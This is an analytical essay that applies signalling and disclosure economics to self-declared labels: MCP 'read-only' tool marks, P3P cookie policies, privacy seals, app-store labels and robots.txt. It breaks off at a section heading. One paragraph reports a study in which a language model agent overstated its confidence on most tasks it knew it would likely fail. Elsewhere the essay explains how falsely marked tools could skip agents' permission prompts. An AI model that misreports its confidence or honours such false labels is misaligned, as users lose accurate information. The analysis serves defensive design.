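# Self-declared trust labels and the incentive to mislabel, from robots.txt to AI agent tool protocols

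## When a self-declared label can be believed

A self-declared trust label is a provider's statement, in a standard format, about its own content, software or conduct, which others use to decide how far to trust it. Websites publish privacy declarations, game studios answer age-rating questionnaires, and advertisers mark their posts as advertising. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling outside software, now read such labels too. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools on outside servers, a tool's developer can mark it "read-only", meaning that the tool looks things up and changes nothing. An application that relies on this label may run the tool without asking its user first.

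A tool's author can set the mark even if the tool deletes files. Doing so takes a few keystrokes, and it may let the tool skip a prompt at which the user would have refused. Why, then, would the author tell the truth? Economists have studied versions of this question since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and salesmen, and their answers apply to software with little change.

The *provider* writes the label and gains or loses depending on how others read it. The *reader* is the person, program or AI agent that acts on it. A *permissive* label, such as "read-only", gives the provider more access, reach or trust if readers believe it. A *restrictive* label, such as "this tool can delete files", reduces some of these if readers believe it, for example by leading to extra checks. A rule for treating labels is *incentive compatible* when telling the truth is each provider's best choice under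 it. If an application waives the permission prompt for every tool marked read-only, its rule is not incentive compatible when the provider of a file-deleting tool does better by lying.

### Shared interests

On its own, the read-only mark is cheap talk, a message that takes no money or effort to send, whether true or false, and that nobody checks. Cheap talk can still be informative. For example, an engineer who writes a clean-up tool for a company's own agents wants those agents to know that it deletes files, because an accidental deletion hurts the engineer too. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. When sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour) in which the sender reveals everything. When their interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives both sides the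 same payoffs as "babbling", in which the receiver learns nothing from the message.

Most cases fall in between, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models them. When interests diverge in this model, the sender reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more the receiver can learn.

Suppose a tool's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reader wants to give the tool that much trust, the provider always wants 0.1 more, and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the trust given and the trust it wants. Exact reports would not stay honest, because every provider would overstate its tool's safety a little. A label with two grades can be believed, however, if "low" covers safety from 0 to 0.3 and "high" covers the rest. The reader then gives 0.15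 trust to tools labeled "low" and 0.65 to tools labeled "high", the averages of the two ranges. A provider whose tool is at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4 trust, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the grades. Providers with less safe tools prefer "low" and those with safer tools prefer "high", so none has a reason to lie. A label with three grades would not be believable when providers want 0.1 extra trust, and once they want 0.25 extra, no label conveys any information. The "high" grade is also much less precise than "low", because it covers 70% of all tools.

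*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a game in which an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it then fails. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-period game, even though a bad reputation can cost the agent its next fee. The researchers then had a language model play the agent. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so a wrong report could not come from poor self-knowledge. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, this pattern of reporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation, and most of that loss came from lost information that even a fully sophisticated user could not recover.

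Shared interests probably explain why most tool authors label their tools correctly, but they offer no protection against an author who wants to do harm, whom the reader most needs to identify.

### A cost that only liars find too high

If anyone can make a statement without expense or effort, a provider who wants to be believed has to do something that a liar would not find worth doing. Spence worked this out for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see schooling, which the applicant chooses and which takes money, time and effort. Spence's critical assumption is that schooling is less of a burden for more productive people.

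In his example, workers in Group I are worth 1 to an employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. Schooling of level *y* costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a threshold *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so each worker buys either exactly *y\** or none. A Group I worker gets 2 − *y\** with schooling and 1 without it, and so buys none if *y\** is above 1. A Group II worker gets 2 − *y\**/2 with schooling and 1 without it, and so buys it if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and each hire confirms the employers' beliefs.

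If both groups faced the same cost *y*, the threshold would have to be above 1 to keep Group I out and below 1 to bring Group II in, which is impossible. The read-only mark has this problem because honest and dishonest authors type the same few characters. An author could instead offer something that disadvantages only dishonest authors, such as running the tool inside a sandbox that blocks all writing. The sandbox wouldn't affect a tool that only reads, but it would prevent a tool built to delete files from doing so.

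Signals of this kind can leave every worker worse off. If Spence's two groups are equally large and nobody buys schooling, employers pay every worker the average, 1.5. A schooling threshold between 1 and 2 lets employers tell the groups apart, but Group I then gets 1 and Group II nets less than 1.5 after schooling costs.

### Provable claims and silence

Some claims come with proof. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) founded the study of sellers who may withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom suggests that a salesman might be unable to lie because a demonstration of the product would expose him or because truth-in-advertising laws bind him.

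The result is known as unravelling. Suppose five providers have tools worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to a reader, and each can prove its tool's value for free. If all five stay silent, the reader values each tool at the average, 50, so the providers of the two best tools gain by disclosing. The remaining tools are worth 0, 25 and 50, which average 25, so the provider of the 50 discloses too. The average then falls to 12.5, and the provider of the 25 discloses. Only the worst provider stays silent, and the reader can infer that its tool is worth 0. Milgrom proves more generally that a salesman discloses everything relevant as long as the buyer responds sensibly to whatever he hears, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be.

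The proof needs strong conditions. Communication must be free, and the buyer must be able to tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that this amounts to the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the example had five more providers, with tools worth 50 on average and no evidence either way, silence could be innocent. The providers of the tools worth 0 and 25 could then hide among them. The reader would value a silent tool at about 39, and the unravelling would stop at 50.

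Disclosure also weakens when buyers have limited attention. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Hotz and Xiao (2006) found that even a high-quality firm may stay silent when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers compare products more sharply, competition drives prices down, and the firms earn less. Sellers stay silent often enough in practice that Dranove and Jin (2010) made the failure of unravelling one of the three main theoretical questions in their survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

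Treating a missing label as a warning sign is useful only where false labels are hard to make. A read-only mark is easy to fake because the tool's author sets it. If a reader treats unmarked tools as dangerous, the author of a dangerous tool will add the mark.

### Claims that only some providers can make

Some claims are partially verifiable, meaning that some providers can fake them and others cannot. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled this by letting the set of messages a person can send depend on the truth about that person. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, gives the example of someone with $10 in his pocket, who can claim to have $20 but cannot put $20 on the table.

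In Green and Laffont's main example, as Strausz retells it, a gatekeeper can admit exactly the right applicants only by using a rule that leads some of them to misreport. There are three types of applicant, and all of them want admission. The gatekeeper wants to refuse type 1 and admit types 2 and 3. Type 1 can report 1 or 2, type 2 can report 2 or 3, and type 3 can only report 3. If the gatekeeper admits everyone who reports 2 or 3, type 1 reports 2 and gets in. If the gatekeeper admits only those who report 3, type 1 is refused, while type 2 gets in by misreporting itself as 3.

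So a label can be useful without being literally true, if the reader knows who can exaggerate and by how much. But under what Green and Laffont call the nested range condition, readers lose nothing by considering only rules that reward the truth. The condition is that if type 1 can pass as type 2, and type 2 can pass as type 3, then type 1 can also pass as type 3.

Whether a field in a label can be believed depends on which providers would be unable to fill it in falsely. Any provider can falsely label a tool "read-only". But only the holder of a company's private key can sign as that company, so a valid digital signature is good evidence of who published a tool, though not of what the tool does.

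### Punishment after an audit

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places provable claims and cheap talk at opposite ends of a continuum. Between them, lying is possible but costly. Part of the cost may come beforehand, in forging documents or building a well-behaved demonstration version of the tool, and the rest afterwards, if someone other than the provider checks the label against the facts (an audit) and punishes the liar. The standard economic treatment of that later cost comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the penalty.

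Let *g* be the gain from a lie that goes undetected, *p* the probability of detection, *F* the sanction and *c* the cost of forging. A liar pays *c* in any case, escapes with *g* with probability 1 − *p*, and pays *F* with probability *p*. The expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* − *c*. A provider who leaves the false label off gets zero, so lying does not pay when

(1 − *p*)*g* ≤ *pF* + *c*.

If a lie is worth 100, an audit catches 2% of liars, and there is no forging cost, the expected gain from lying is 98. The expected penalty is 0.02*F, so the sanction F must be at least 4,900, or 49 times the value of the lie. A forging cost of 50 would lower that minimum to 2,400.

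Raising *F* to deter mislabeling costs less than employing auditors, but it also increases what honest providers lose when they are flagged by mistake. If auditors wrongly flag 1% of honest providers and impose the same 4,900 on them, each honest provider loses 49 on average. The table shows how this average loss grows as detection gets worse, with *g* at 100, *c* at zero and the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%.

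| Share of liars caught | Smallest sanction that deters | Average loss to an honest provider |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 900 | 9 |
| 2% | 4,900 | 49 |
| 0.2% | 49,900 | 499 |

In the 2% case, an honest provider does better to leave the mark off if it is worth less than about 50 to them. Hobbyists and small firms are the first to drop it. A liar who stands to gain 1,000 is not deterred, since the expected profit is still 882. Stopping that liar would take a sanction of 49,000, which would cost each honest provider 490 on average. Harsh penalties combined with noisy audits can therefore drive out honest small providers while the liars who gain the most keep using the label.

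Audits help when they flag liars more often than honest providers. If they flagged both equally often, both would face the same risk, and no sanction could separate them. If auditors caught 20% of liars with the same 1% rate of false alarms, a sanction of 400 would be enough, and honest providers would lose only 4 on average.

Some labels are also easier to audit than others. A single deletion proves a read-only label false, but a claim of reliability is harder to disprove because reliable tools sometimes fail. Honest reporting breaks down for this reason in the game that Arghal and colleagues studied. A user who believes the agent reports honestly blames a failure on bad luck, so the agent can bluff without losing its reputation for honesty.

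### Providers who come back under a new name

The deterrence condition assumes that the sanction affects the provider who lied, but online it often affects only the name the provider used. A provider who can drop a disgraced name and return under a new one never loses more than it would by switching names, whatever penalty the rules threaten. Suppose that loss is 20, for a new account and a little lost standing. With the earlier numbers, the liar then faces an expected loss of 0.4 against an expected gain of 98. Auditors would have to catch five of every six liars to deter the lie.

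Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how cooperation changes when people can easily change names. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. A public record shows what each name has done. If players cannot change names, a simple convention keeps nearly everyone honest. Each player cheats only those who broke the convention in the previous round. If players can change names easily, a cheater can escape the record by returning as a newcomer.

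Cooperation can still survive if established players treat newcomers badly at the start, often enough that nobody with a good record wants to begin again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues", and they prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes no other arrangement does noticeably better. In their model, when a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are rare, the group achieves about 95% of what full cooperation would give. The loss falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. For agent tools, the result suggests that readers have good reason to discount an unknown author's permissive labels, even though most unknown authors are honest.

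Alternatively, a community can charge an entry fee for each new name, which makes starting again expensive. But the fee has to be the same for everyone. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, and a fee large enough to restrain the wealthy keeps the poor out altogether. They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and issues a single pseudonym for each community, using a cryptographic method that prevents the intermediary from knowing who received which pseudonym. Other players can then distrust anyone without such a pseudonym. This restores full cooperation in the model while keeping real names private, but somebody has to verify identities at the start, and easily replaced names became common largely because nobody wanted to do that.

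### Permissive labels need backing, restrictive ones mostly do not

All these difficulties concern permissive labels. A reader can usually act on a restrictive label whoever sends it. If an author declares that a tool can delete files, for example, an agent can ask for confirmation before each call. The author gives up some access by declaring this and so would seldom do it falsely, and a false declaration only makes the user answer an unnecessary prompt. However, too many unnecessary prompts will teach users to click through them, and a label that restricts a tool in one respect can make it more attractive in another.

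In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 tools with no audits and no penalties, 600 only read data and are marked read-only. Another 390 can change data, and their authors disclose this. The last ten are malicious but are also marked read-only. The labels give the reader valuable information about the 390 tools, none of which is malicious. But among the 610 tools marked read-only, the malicious share is 1.6%, up from 1% in the whole collection, because honest disclosure has removed the 390 from that group. A reader who drops all checks for tools marked read-only therefore drops them for all ten malicious tools.

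On 1 April 2003, Steven Bellovin, then at AT&T Labs, published *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), a joke specification in the series that also carries the internet's real standards. It uses the one unused bit in an internet packet's header as an "evil bit", which senders set to 1 on packets they mean as an attack and leave at 0 on harmless ones. Attack programs must set the bit. Firewalls must drop every incoming packet that has it set and must not drop any packet that doesn't, and computers should take no defensive measures against packets with the bit at 0. Bellovin adds that firewalls "will not be able to do their jobs properly" if faulty components fail to set the bit.

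The specification is right to have firewalls drop packets labeled as attacks by their senders. This loses very little, since hardly anyone would set the bit on a harmless packet. But the instruction to let in all other packets without any defense is absurd, because every competent attacker will leave the bit at 0.

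## Privacy declarations: P3P, trust seals and app-store labels

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published as a web standard in 2002, let websites describe their handling of personal data in a fixed, machine-readable format. A browser could compare that description with its user's preferences, so the user didn't have to read the site's privacy policy. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, also used these descriptions to decide which cookies to accept. That use is the closest precedent for an AI application that skips a permission prompt because a tool's author has marked the tool read-only.

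A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser and gets back on later visits. Third-party cookies come from companies whose content appears on other sites' pages, such as advertising networks, and let those companies follow a person from site to site. These companies had the most to lose if browsers rejected their cookies.

### How Internet Explorer read a compact policy

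P3P policies came in two formats. A full policy was a detailed file, while a compact policy summarised a site's use of cookies in codes of three or four characters, which the site sent with the cookie. For example, IND meant that the site might keep data indefinitely, TELo meant that it might telephone people to sell them things unless they opted out, and NID meant that it kept nothing that could identify them. The standard required sites with a compact policy to publish a full one too, and to make the compact statements "in good faith".

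Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 filtered cookies using only the compact policy. Microsoft (2001) called a cookie "unsatisfactory" if the site declared in that policy that it used identifiable personal data for secondary purposes without giving the user a choice. At the default setting, which most people never changed, the browser treated third-party cookies as follows.

| What the site sent with a third-party cookie | What Internet Explorer did |
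|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejected the cookie |
| A policy admitting to an unsatisfactory use | Rejected the cookie |
| A policy without such an admission | Accepted the cookie |
| Codes that do not exist in the standard | Accepted the cookie |

The last row follows from two design choices. P3P codes stated what a site did, so omitting a code amounted to denying the practice. Dean Hachamovitch, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Internet Explorer, explained in a post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft: Google circumventing IE cookie protections too* that the standard also told browsers to ignore codes they did not recognise, which left room for later additions. Internet Explorer looked for combinations of codes that indicated objectionable practices and accepted the cookie if it found none, without checking whether the required codes were there.

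Internet Explorer treated a site that sent no policy as the worst case, just as buyers in Milgrom's model assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing. If a site did send a policy, however, the browser treated anything missing from it as acceptable. The best way for a site to get its cookies accepted was therefore to send a policy with almost nothing in it.

### What the sites sent

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how sites responded to these rules. The team was not hostile to P3P, since Lorrie Cranor had served on the steering group that worked on its specification, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010). The researchers started with 55,636 web addresses, most from the stored results of a search engine that indexed P3P policies and the rest from lists of popular sites, advertising networks and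 sites with a privacy seal. In August 2010 they collected compact policies from 33,139 of these addresses.

The team had too many policies to check against what the sites did with data. It wrote software to find policies that contained nonexistent codes, lacked codes the standard required, or contradicted themselves, for instance by declaring telemarketing but no collection of phone numbers. A false policy would pass if its codes were valid and consistent, so the results are a lower bound on the number of inaccurate policies.

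The software found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. About 19% of all policies lacked required codes and 12% contained invalid ones. Only 21% of the sites had the full policy the standard required. Many of the errors look innocent, such as OPT typed for OTP, and six domains that hosted large numbers of websites accounted for almost 40% of the faulty policies. But Internet Explorer would have accepted third-party cookies from all but 263 of the sites with faulty policies. Among the 21,963 policies without detectable errors, only 118 disclosed practices that would have caused the browser to block a cookie. Some of the other sites may have had no such practices to disclose, but this is unlikely to be true of nearly all of them.

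The best evidence of motive comes from codes that sites copied from each other. A Microsoft support page recommended the string "CAO PSA OUR" to developers whose cookies Internet Explorer was blocking by mistake. In P3P, this means that users can see their contact details and some other data about them, that the site does research without linking it to anyone's identity, and that it passes data only to companies that help it fulfil requests. The string lacks the codes for what data the site collects and how long it keeps them. Leon and colleagues found it on 2,756 sites, about a quarter of those with faulty policies.

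Another string came from a post on the O'Reilly technology blog, which promised that it would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It appeared on 4,360 sites, only 12 of which had a full P3P policy. The researchers examined 30 of these sites by hand. Half had no human-readable privacy policy, and only ten had one that mentioned cookies. None of those ten policies matched the codes. Yet the string contained no formal error, so the software had counted all 4,360 sites as correct. If the codes were false on most of them, the overall share of inaccurate policies was closer to a half than a third.

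Some of the largest sites had compact policies that described almost none of their privacy practices. Amazon's consisted of a single invented code, AMZN. Facebook's was HONK in 2009 and, by 2010, two real codes that covered only how to settle disputes. Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the cookie filter and did not consider whether their codes were accurate.

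### The dispute of 2012

In February 2012 Hachamovitch publicly accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's privacy settings. Google had been sending an English sentence, "This is not a P3P policy!", with a link to an explanation, in place of the P3P codes. A person would read this as a refusal to take part, but Internet Explorer treated the words as unknown codes and ignored them. It then accepted the cookie because it had found no code that was grounds for blocking it.

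In a reply that GeekWire printed in full, Rachel Whetstone, a Google senior vice president, described P3P as a "self-declaration" protocol that was "widely non-operational", citing the Carnegie Mellon figures and the advice on Microsoft's support site. She argued that newer features, such as Facebook's "Like" buttons and signing in to other sites with a Google account, could not work under Microsoft's rules, and that Google had been open about its approach. She also called Microsoft's advice a major reason for the 11,176 faulty policies, although the recommended string accounts for only about a quarter of them.

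Facebook was doing the same thing. Cubrilovic (2012) showed in *Facebook and many other sites also bypass Internet Explorer privacy controls* that Facebook used its header to state that it had no P3P policy and to link to a page that described the standard as out of date. Cubrilovic also searched an archive of responses from the 10,000 most popular sites and found almost 500 with invalid P3P headers.

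Google and Facebook were right that few people still took P3P seriously. But a company that only wanted to opt out could have sent no header. Internet Explorer would then have rejected its third-party cookies, and the buttons would have stopped working. Anyone who looked at the header could read an honest statement in English, but the browser, which decided whether to accept the cookies, treated that statement as an acceptable policy.

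Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) describes the company's remedy, a stricter check that users of Internet Explorer 10 and 11 could turn on in the advanced settings. The browser would then refuse any compact policy that contained an undefined code. This stopped Google's sentence and Amazon's AMZN, but not the O'Reilly string, which consisted entirely of valid codes. A dishonest site can quickly get past a format check by copying a better string, so the check is no substitute for an audit. The setting was also off by default, so few sites probably had much reason to change their policies.

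The standard's designers had expected the law to deal with companies that made false declarations. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, wrote in 1999 that a company that broke its declared promises would be committing fraud, and that "Software can't solve this problem." In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. But by the time of the Carnegie Mellon study, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had brought no case over a machine-readable policy, so the chance of a penalty in the deterrence condition was close to zero.

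W3C stopped developing P3P in the mid-2000s because, according to its *PLING* page, too few browser makers were willing to implement the next version. Microsoft later removed P3P from Internet Explorer 11 on Windows 10 and never built it into Edge. Eric Lawrence, who wrote Microsoft's 2013 post, said in *Cookie Controls, Revisited* (2018) that major sites made fraudulent statements, regulators did not act, and the complicated system collapsed.

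### Trust seals and the sites that buy them

A certifier that examines each site before vouching for it could in principle provide the check that P3P lacked. TRUSTe, the best-known of these certifiers, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. But Leon and colleagues found errors in 34% of the compact policies on TRUSTe-certified sites, the same rate as in their whole sample.

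In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether certified sites were safer to use. Edelman, who sat on the advisory board of the web-safety company SiteAdvisor, matched its ratings with TRUSTe's member list for about half a million of the web's most popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, entered a fresh email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

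In SiteAdvisor's tests, 50 of the 924 certified sites in this group (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. Certified sites tend to be larger and more complex, so they have more ways to fail an automated test. But the difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and in separate tests that accounted for traffic and type of site.

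A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. By Edelman's figures, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites were certified, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal, even though about 95% of certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

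Economists call this pattern adverse selection, meaning that an offer disproportionately attracts the people it was supposed to keep out. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-descriptions, so the fee and paperwork were about the same burden for dishonest sites as for honest ones and, unlike the schooling in Spence's example, could not separate the two. The seal probably most benefited sites that visitors had reason to doubt, since the maker of an unfamiliar toolbar may gain many customers from a seal while a well-known company gains few.

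TRUSTe also had little reason to turn applicants away, since its income came from the sites it certified. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked two certifications in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from the start of 2003 and did not require any member to change its practices as a result.

Visitors should learn to ignore a worthless seal, and sites should stop paying for it, but Edelman suggests that this can take a long time when visitors learn slowly, because later, worse members benefit from the good reputation of the first ones. Old member lists fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. But the comparison assumes that the sites had not changed by the time SiteAdvisor rated them.

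TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusions, which he had circulated in an earlier draft. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but Edelman's result could still hold if the applicants were worse than average to begin with. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, which seems plausible, though the study did not test it.

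A stricter certifier, BBBOnLine, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a satisfactory complaints record and a detailed evaluation. Three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, but the numbers are too small to establish that its seal indicated a trustworthy site. Its slow checks led to a backlog, it issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

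The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe, announcing a settlement in November 2014 over TRUSTe's claim that it re-examined every certified company each year. According to the FTC, TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 per skipped check, far below the highest annual fee for a seal. TRUSTe's claim about its own checks was itself a self-declared label, and nobody had audited it for years.

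### Labels in the app stores

Apple and Google revived the privacy declaration in the 2020s, this time for people to read. Since December 2020, each app's page in Apple's App Store has shown a label listing the data the app collects and what it uses them for. Google's Play store has a similar "Data safety" section, which covers 38 types of data. Developers fill in both. Apple also requires them to declare the data collected by third-party components in the app, such as ready-made packages for advertising or for counting users. Apple has said that it does not verify the answers.

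Phones don't use an app's privacy label to decide whether to block its data collection, so a false label gains a developer less than a false compact policy gained a website. It can still make an app look better than its competitors. *Disclosure Divergence*, a study of Google's labels, observes that most users see the label first and turn to the privacy policy only if something worries them.

Early checks found that the labels were informative but often false. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) examined iOS apps and found that 69% of those labelled as collecting no data sent data to a known tracking company's servers at first launch, compared with 91% of those that declared some collection. The 69% figure may slightly overstate the share of false labels, because Apple counts data as collected only if the recipient can keep access to it for an extended period.

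Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iOS apps and compared the data they sent over the internet with their privacy labels. They found that 3,423 apps (67%) broke Apple's rules. Most of these left out data that they sent, 1,628 gave a wrong purpose for some data, and 677 gave only some of the purposes. The team had collected 366,685 apps, far too many to run, so it drew its sample from those that used sensitive phone functions or had labels that disagreed with their privacy policies. The rate for the whole store is therefore probably lower.

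Newer audits suggest the problem has persisted. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each and found that 58% had at least one disclosure violation, and that apps had not properly disclosed more than 60% of the data flows. The 58% includes faults in privacy policies and "privacy manifests" as well as in labels, so the share of apps with a false label may be smaller. A privacy manifest is a machine-readable declaration that Apple has required since May 2024, mainly for its own review process and automated compliance tools. Like P3P's compact policies, the manifests were often incomplete or wrong.

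Google requires every developer to complete its Data safety form, but not all do. *KeyDroid* (2025) cites a May 2023 survey in which only 46.8% of apps reported any data. Coverage had improved a year later but was still far from complete. *PrivPRISM* (2026) compared Data safety declarations with privacy policies and with the apps' code, and found that apps often failed to declare financial and location data. A manual review of the 50 worst-scoring games found discrepancies in all of them, and their privacy policies listed on average three more kinds of data than their labels did.

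### Confusion and strategy

None of these audits can establish what a developer intended, and confusion clearly caused many of the errors. Xiao and colleagues examined the instructions that 18 prominent suppliers of app components gave developers for filling in Apple's label, and found 14 sets incomplete, wrong or vague. Flurry, an analytics supplier, collected precise location from 76 of the apps, but its instructions did not tell developers to declare this. A developer who followed them carefully would have published a false label in good faith. Xiong and colleagues likewise trace most of the undisclosed data flows to third-party components, and attribute some of the rest to ambiguities in Apple's categories.

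Most of the errors found in these studies are omissions, but this is weak evidence of deceit. A developer who is merely confused should sometimes declare too much, and audits of data flows are poor at detecting that. If an app sends data that its label omits, the label is wrong, whereas an app that doesn't send some declared data during a 20-minute test may send them later.

The games in *PrivPRISM* are more suggestive of intent, because the two statements being compared come from the same provider. Somebody at the company knew about the extra data, or at least wrote them into the policy, and the shorter list appeared where, as *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) notes, most users look first. Yet a third of these games linked to a privacy policy that named a different developer, which looks more like carelessness than design. The games were also the worst cases the researchers could find, so they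 are weak evidence about ordinary apps.

Deliberate lying is better documented for P3P, where thousands of sites copied codes that bloggers had published as a way past the filter. For app labels, the incentive probably works mostly through neglect, since even honest mistakes tend to favour the people who make them. A developer who investigates every component will usually get a longer and less attractive label, while one who doesn't is unlikely to be challenged. Suppliers have a similar reason to keep their instructions short, since developers may avoid a component that adds "precise location" to their label.

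More checking would change this, but it takes outsiders a lot of work. Other software has no way to operate the Vision Pro, so Xiong and colleagues had to build a mechanism to press the headset's physical buttons and a device that posed as a Bluetooth mouse. The stores can check much more easily. *KeyDroid* points out that Google could, in principle, often verify whether an app collects sensitive data and compare the result with the developer's declaration.

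## Robots.txt and the names crawlers give themselves

Robots.txt is a text file in which a website asks crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, to stay away from some or all of its pages. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, and in 2022 Koster, Illyes and colleagues turned it into an internet standard, *RFC 9309*. Browser makers gave up on P3P, but robots.txt is still in daily use, and many publishers now rely on it to refuse companies that collect text for training AI models. A short file might look like this:

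```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first group of lines is a request that GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, fetch nothing. The second is a request that every other crawler skip the drafts folder. A crawler that follows the standard obeys the group with its own name, or the group marked with an asterisk if no group names it.

A crawler sends its name to a site in the User-Agent field, a line of text that accompanies a web request. Browsers use the same field to identify themselves, for example as Chrome on a Mac. Operators choose their crawlers' names and, under the standard, should include them in the field.

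A site uses robots.txt to state what it wants crawlers to do, and each crawler declares its own name. The site's statement can't be false in the way a privacy label can, because it only expresses a wish, but a crawler can ignore it. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise sites that need real control to use a proper security measure, such as a login. The crawler's name can be false, and changing it takes one line of code. The name is therefore the self-declared trust label, with the crawler's operator as its provider and the site as its reader.

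### What each side gains

Sites may give the same crawler name different levels of access. Many sites give Googlebot, the crawler behind Google's search engine, more access than other crawlers, so an impostor can gain by using its name. According to data cited in *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often ban by name and also the one they most often explicitly allow.

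An operator can also withhold its crawler's name by sending the User-Agent line of an ordinary browser. A public website can't assume the worst about a visitor that gives no crawler name, as buyers in Milgrom's model do about a silent seller, because human readers don't give one either. The site therefore treats the crawler as a person until other evidence identifies it.

For most of the web's history, search engines had little reason to hide their identity or disobey robots.txt. Chowdhury describes an unwritten bargain in which sites admitted crawlers and search engines sent visitors back. Because sites wanted to be found, the pages they closed off were probably ones search engines didn't need. The gain from breaking the rules, *g* in the deterrence condition, was therefore small.

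AI companies send websites far fewer visitors per page crawled than Google does. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web and sells tools for blocking bots, publishes how many pages each company's crawlers request for every visit the company refers. Chowdhury reports that in mid-2026 the ratio was about 5 for Google, 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. Anthropic's ratio had been 286,000 in January 2025, and part of the later fall came as the company split its traffic among several crawlers. The ratios may overstate the imbalance because visits from phone apps often arrive with no record of their source.

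If a visit is worth two cents to a publisher, every 1,000 pages crawled bring it visits worth about $4 from Google, ten cents from Perplexity and one cent from Anthropic. Google's referrals may also be shrinking. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and in 8% of those with one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

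Many publishers responded by closing their sites to AI crawlers. Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 web domains whose text had gone into three widely used training collections. It found that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from the most actively maintained domains that was covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than a quarter. Smaller sites have been slower to restrict them. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13% of 668,523 websites had rules for named AI crawlers in September 2026.

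These bans cover whole sites, including the pages that AI companies most want, so *g* is now much larger. A ban can also hurt the publisher. PPC Land (2026) cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Some crawlers, including Google's, serve both search and AI products, and a site can't use robots.txt to allow one use and block the other. Cloudflare estimates that Google supplies about 88% of sites' referral traffic, so most publishers can't risk blocking its crawler.

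### How often crawlers obey

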